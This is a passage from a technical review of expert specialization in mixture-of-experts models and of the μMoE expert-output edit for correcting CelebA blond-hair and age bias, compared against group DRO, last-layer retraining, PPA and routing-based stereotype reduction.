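In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue that specialization comes from how a model represents its inputs, not from the gate. The gate in a typical MoE is a linear map, so two tokens with similar hidden states must receive similar scores. The researchers confirmed this in five models. Tokens with different hidden states could still use the same experts.

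They also collected solutions to 30 competition math problems from 60 language models and ran the texts through three MoEs. Solutions by different models to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. This counts against the idea that experts specialize in mathematical topics. It is weaker evidence against specialization in the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe, because two solutions to one problem can differ greatly in wording and format.

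*The Illusion of Specialization* reports that a few experts receive much of the routing weight in every subject. The study divided a multiple-choice exam benchmark into nine subject areas and ran it through three MoEs. In the layers the paper highlights, groups of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight across all subjects. Many of the tokens that consistently activated these experts were question words and common words such as "the", while specialist terms were spread over other experts.

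By default, the study measured routing only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token may be much the same across subjects, which would exaggerate the overlap. Wang and colleagues give another reason for caution. The later layers of GPT-OSS-20B used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns separated once the model began to generate an answer.

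The shared experts appear to matter. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, suppressing them in any one of the representative layers reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Unlike the μMoE ablation, this test rescaled the remaining weights. The study didn't systematically compare the result with suppressing other experts, so it can't show that the shared experts are uniquely important.

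Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, suggest interpreting the path a token takes through experts in successive layers, rather than single experts. They recorded the top expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of GPT-OSS-20B and grouped tokens that followed the same path. The tokens in a group often shared a meaning across languages, such as the English word "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents, even though the individual experts were polysemantic. If this holds for MoEs in general, editing one expert would affect several unrelated meanings, and a targeted edit would have to involve several layers.

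### What could carry over to μMoE

The argument about linear gates applies most directly to μMoE, whose gate also starts with a linear map. It may also explain the ImageNet results. Fine-tuning trains CLIP to separate the 1,000 classes, so a gate that receives CLIP's final features can easily divide images by class. The experts' specialization would then come largely from CLIP itself. Text has no such existing division into classes, which is consistent with the GPT-2 experts being more mixed.

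Lasy and colleagues also argue that text contains far more narrow categories than any layer has experts, so each expert must cover several. A μMoE with 256 experts should have the same problem, though it should be less severe with many thousands. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with that many experts.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found a similar trend in toy networks that had to compress and reconstruct 100 features. It compared a dense network with MoEs of 4, 10 and 20 experts, all with the same total number of parameters. Superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. However, these were small nonlinear experts with top-k routing, and each expert shrank as their number rose. Lasy and colleagues add that an expert can represent its own features cleanly while the gate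 still sends it unrelated kinds of input.

They argue that the gate would do so because unrelated inputs rarely occur together, so one expert can process both with little interference. This could also happen with linear experts, because a linear map can treat inputs that lie along independent directions separately, and a μMoE expert with a rank in the hundreds has room for many such directions. Lasy and colleagues also blame load-balancing losses, which can push similar inputs toward different experts when training batches are small. μMoE doesn't use these losses, though the batch normalization in its vision models may have a related effect.

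The findings about groups of dominant experts are harder to apply to μMoE. Its ImageNet classifiers used their experts fairly evenly, whereas MxD tended to rely on one common expert. Herbst and colleagues' findings about neurons don't apply directly either, since a linear expert contains no neurons.

The method of Zhuo and colleagues could work on μMoE layers almost unchanged, because a μMoE layer's output is also a weighted sum of its experts' outputs. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on that output and calculate each expert's share of every feature. In a GPT-2 block with two μMoE layers, the calculation would cover only the second layer's experts, whose input already depends on the first layer. Researchers could still use it to measure specialization in text without class labels, which Oldfield and colleagues call an important direction for future research.

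## Correcting demographic bias by editing expert outputs

If experts specialize, it should be possible to correct a model's mistakes on one kind of input without retraining it. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* tests this on CelebA, which contains about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "young" and "blond hair". The researchers fine-tuned CLIP with a 128-expert CPμMoE as its final layer. The layer returns a score for each label, and a positive score means yes.

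The μMoE model does badly on two rare groups, blond men and old women. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that blond men appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Over 94% of the blond people in those images are women, so a model can reduce its training loss by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. The μMoE model recognized blond hair in about 88% of blond women but only 41% of blond men. It recognized 56% of old women as old, compared with about 75% of old men. "Old" here means only that an image lacks the "young" label. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) cautions that CelebA's labels are not verified ages or gender identities.

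### How the edit works

The researchers choose a group and an output to correct, such as blond men and the "blond hair" score. They run the group's training images through the model, record the expert coefficients a for each image, and average them into a vector ā. This vector describes how heavily the group uses each expert. They then add one term to the chosen output o:

yₒ = aᵀWₒz + λāᵀa

Wₒ holds every expert's weights for output o, and λ sets the size and direction of the correction. The magnitude of λ is N, the number of experts, and its sign is chosen to push the score toward "blond" or "old". The other 39 outputs do not change.

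The dot product āᵀa measures how much an image uses the same experts as the group. Suppose a layer has four experts, λ is 4, and blond men have average coefficients ā = (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Two images each start with a "blond hair" score of −1.5.

| Image | Coefficients a | āᵀa | Correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0.62 | 2.48 | 0.98 |
| Dark-haired woman | (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.03 | 0.12 | −1.38 |

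The model now classifies the first person as blond and still classifies the second as not blond. But the correction depends only on the coefficients, so a dark-haired man whose image had the same coefficients as the blond man's would also gain 2.48. The model would then wrongly classify him as blond unless his original score was below −2.48.

The correction is also larger when the group uses fewer experts. If the group used all N experts equally, every image would gain 1, because the coefficients sum to one. If it used only k experts equally, an image that relied entirely on those experts would gain N/k. With 128 experts, the gain would be 4 for a group that used 32 of them and 32 for a group that used four. A gain of 32 would probably overwhelm the original score. The researchers note that λ may need tuning in other settings.

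### Results on CelebA

Oldfield and colleagues compared the edit with three other corrections. Oversampling repeats the rare group's images during training until there are as many blond men as blond women, or as many old women as old men. Adversarial debiasing trains the model to remove information about gender from its internal representation. The uniform shift is a special case of the edit that adds 2.5 to every image's score, with ā set to a vector of ones and λ to 2.5.

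The tables give averages over ten runs, in percent or percentage points. The equality-of-opportunity gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognizes the attribute in people who have it. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across four groups, such as blond men, blond women, other men and other women. "Lowest group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

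**Blond hair**

| Method | Blond men | Opportunity gap | Spread | Lowest group | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 34.6 | 53.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 95.83 |
| CPμMoE, no correction | 40.9 | 47.6 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 95.89 |
| Oversampling | 65.5 | 22.6 | 13.1 | 65.5 | 95.75 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 19.3 | 63.0 | 32.5 | 19.3 | 95.03 |
| Uniform shift | 84.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 | 84.1 | 92.45 |
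| Expert edit | 84.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 84.6 | 94.90 |

**Age**

| Method | Old women | Opportunity gap | Spread | Lowest group | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 51.6 | 22.6 | 18.5 | 51.6 | 88.94 |
| CPμMoE, no correction | 55.5 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 55.5 | 89.05 |
| Oversampling | 66.9 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 66.9 | 89.01 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 42.4 | 27.4 | 22.6 | 42.4 | 87.79 |
| Uniform shift | 84.3 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 70.0 | 83.37 |
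| Expert edit | 86.6 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 75.6 | 84.65 |

For blond hair, the edit more than doubled accuracy on blond men and did best on every fairness metric. The uniform shift raised accuracy on blond men almost as much but lowered overall accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the edit. This difference is the best evidence that the expert coefficients are useful here, since they keep the edit from affecting most other images.

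The age results are more mixed. The edit gave the highest accuracy on old women, but oversampling and the uniform shift left smaller opportunity gaps. Oversampling also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, while the edit lowered it by 4.4 points. The edit's overall accuracy was 1.3 points higher than the uniform shift's, about half the margin for blond hair, so the gate may separate old women from other people less cleanly.

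The edit moves scores in only one direction, so every new error comes from classifying someone without blond hair as blond or a young person as old. The opportunity gap doesn't count these errors because it covers only people who have the attribute. According to *HSFM* (2026), the test set has 180 blond men, so the edit classifies about 79 more of them correctly, but total correct answers fall by about 200 out of roughly 20,000.

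The comparison with the uniform shift also tests only one setting of each method. The researchers chose a shift of 2.5 because it gave the best results, but fixed λ at N for the edit. Both methods trade overall accuracy for accuracy on the rare group, so testing a range of values would show more clearly how much better the edit's trade-off is.

Adversarial debiasing made the bias worse. The researchers suspect that the representation still contained features correlated with gender, such as makeup. Even without correction, the μMoE did slightly better on both groups than the linear layer. Extra parameters alone don't seem to explain this, because a linear model with 827,000 parameters, compared with the μMoE's 578,000, classified only 35.3% of blond men correctly.

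### What the edit changes

Each expert already has a bias, a constant that it adds to each output. Writing the output as a sum over experts shows that the edit only changes these constants:

yₒ = Σₙ aₙ(wₙₒᵀz + bₙₒ + λāₙ)

Here wₙₒ and bₙₒ are expert n's weights and bias for output o. The edit raises the bias by λāₙ and leaves the weights unchanged. In a CPμMoE, this is equivalent to adding one rank-one term to the factorization, which would increase the model's rank from 512 to 513.

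The results therefore show that the gate can distinguish the group's images well enough for a targeted correction, but not that the bias came from the weights of the experts that the group uses. The edit would work just as well if the bias came from CLIP's features, which all the experts share. The ablation tests on ImageNet don't settle this either, since they show which classes depend on an expert, not where a bias originates. A more direct test would be to change the weights of a few experts and check whether the bias disappears.

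The edit may not need experts. A researcher could train a small classifier to detect blond men from CLIP's features, then raise the "blond hair" score of an ordinary linear layer whenever the classifier detected one. The μMoE paper doesn't test this alternative. A μMoE has the advantage that its gate provides such a detector without further training.

The edit therefore also depends on the model continuing to represent the group. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the related point, about bias correction in general, that high accuracy on the worst group doesn't prove that a network's features have stopped encoding the misleading attribute.

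The edit requires group labels for some training images but none at test time. Computing ā takes only forward passes, and subtracting the correction restores the original model. However, the researchers tested the edit on only two groups in one dataset and corrected one group at a time. Corrections for several groups on the same output would add up, so an image that used experts from more than one group could receive too large a shift.

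### Other methods for the blond-hair task

Several methods that don't use experts reach higher accuracy on blond men. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives more weight during training to groups with high loss. This raised the lowest group accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 47.8% to 88.9%. Sampling every group at the same rate gave 83.3%. Without strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly, group DRO did no better than ordinary training.

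Retraining only the last layer takes less compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, then replaced its final layer with one fitted to held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. The validation set has only 182 blond men, so a balanced set contains 728 images, 182 from each of the four groups. They averaged the final-layer weights fitted to ten such sets, and the lowest group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

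They conclude that ordinary training already learns the relevant features but gives misleading ones too much weight in the final layer. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced. It brought no improvement when those data were as unbalanced as the training set.

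Newer methods can do without group labels in training. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, kept CLIP frozen and trained only linear classifiers on its image features. Their method, PPA, has three steps:

1. It removes the directions that correspond to the class names from the image features. A classifier trained on what remains has to rely more on misleading cues such as gender, and the images it gets wrong become the presumed minority.
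2. A second classifier learns to predict both the class and the presumed group. Its training loss includes an offset based on the logarithm of each group's share of the data, which keeps the classifier from favoring common groups.
3. Adding up the group weights for each class gives the final classifier.

PPA and the μMoE edit both adjust scores by group, but PPA derives the size of the adjustment from how common the group is, while the μMoE edit sets λ to N without a comparable justification. If the groups were known, PPA's offset would be about 4.8 for blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training set, and 2.0 for blond women, who make up 14%.

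The most recent of these methods is CHORD, from *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It is designed to find atypical images by comparing several representations of the same data, and it then retrains the last layer with more weight on those images. On four standard benchmarks, it had higher worst-group accuracy than the other methods in the comparison that work without labels for the misleading attribute. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) reports results for DAT, which corrects CLIP, a model closer to the one in the μMoE experiments, without training it on CelebA.

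| Method | Model | Group labels for fitting | Lowest group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μMoE edit | CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | Yes | 84.6 | 94.9 |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | Yes | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Equal group sampling | ResNet-50 | Yes | 83.3 | 92.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | ResNet-50 | Yes | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| PPA | CLIP ResNet-50, frozen | No | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| PPA | CLIP ViT-L/14, frozen | No | 90.4 | 91.0 |
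| DAT | CLIP ViT-B/32, frozen | No | 78.5 | 87.1 |

The μMoE edit has a lower worst-group accuracy than most of these methods but the highest average accuracy. A larger λ might improve results on blond men but lower the average somewhat. The edit and last-layer retraining differ by only 3.7 points, or about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set.

The μMoE model also predicts 40 attributes at once, while the trained alternatives in the table learn only hair color. PPA fits its classifiers without group labels, but uses such labels on validation data to select the final model. The choice of network matters as well, since group DRO reached only 84.1% when Zhu and colleagues applied it to the frozen CLIP ResNet-50. These differences prevent a strict ranking, but the results show that ordinary networks can correct the bias about as well or better without a special layer.

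### Bias and experts in other MoEs

Two studies from 2026 examine whether routing can help correct bias in conventional MoEs. Hwang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*, trained a four-expert model on CelebA to predict attributes such as attractiveness. The gate tended to send each demographic group to a few experts. The μMoE edit uses this kind of separation, but Hwang treats it as a source of bias and adds a training term that encourages the gate to spread its weight across more experts.

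The gate term made little difference to fairness. For attractiveness, giving rare groups more weight in the training loss reduced the average accuracy gap between men and women from 13.3 to 4.2 points. Adding the gate term reduced it only to 4.1, although it also recovered 0.4 points of overall accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting for the imbalance in the data, which does not require experts.

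In *Limited Stereotype Control Through Routing Reweighting in MoE Language Models*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tried to reduce stereotyping in five language models with 8 to 128 experts per layer. They identified the experts whose use changed most when a prompt mentioned a demographic group, then lowered those experts' routing probabilities in selected layers. They measured how often a model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in a pair. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Before the intervention, the four models that received it did so between 60.5% and 68.4% of the time.

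The intervention changed these rates by at most 1.3 points, even though it altered the set of active experts for nearly every token in two of the models. Random changes to the routing had effects of similar size. In the tests used to choose the settings for the fifth model, no intervention strength brought the rate closer to half.

The μMoE edit is easier because it adds a correction directly to a single output whose desired direction is known. Lee and colleagues changed only which experts processed the text, so their method could work only if the experts that responded to demographic terms also produced the stereotypes. Their result suggests that an expert can respond to a group without causing the bias against it.
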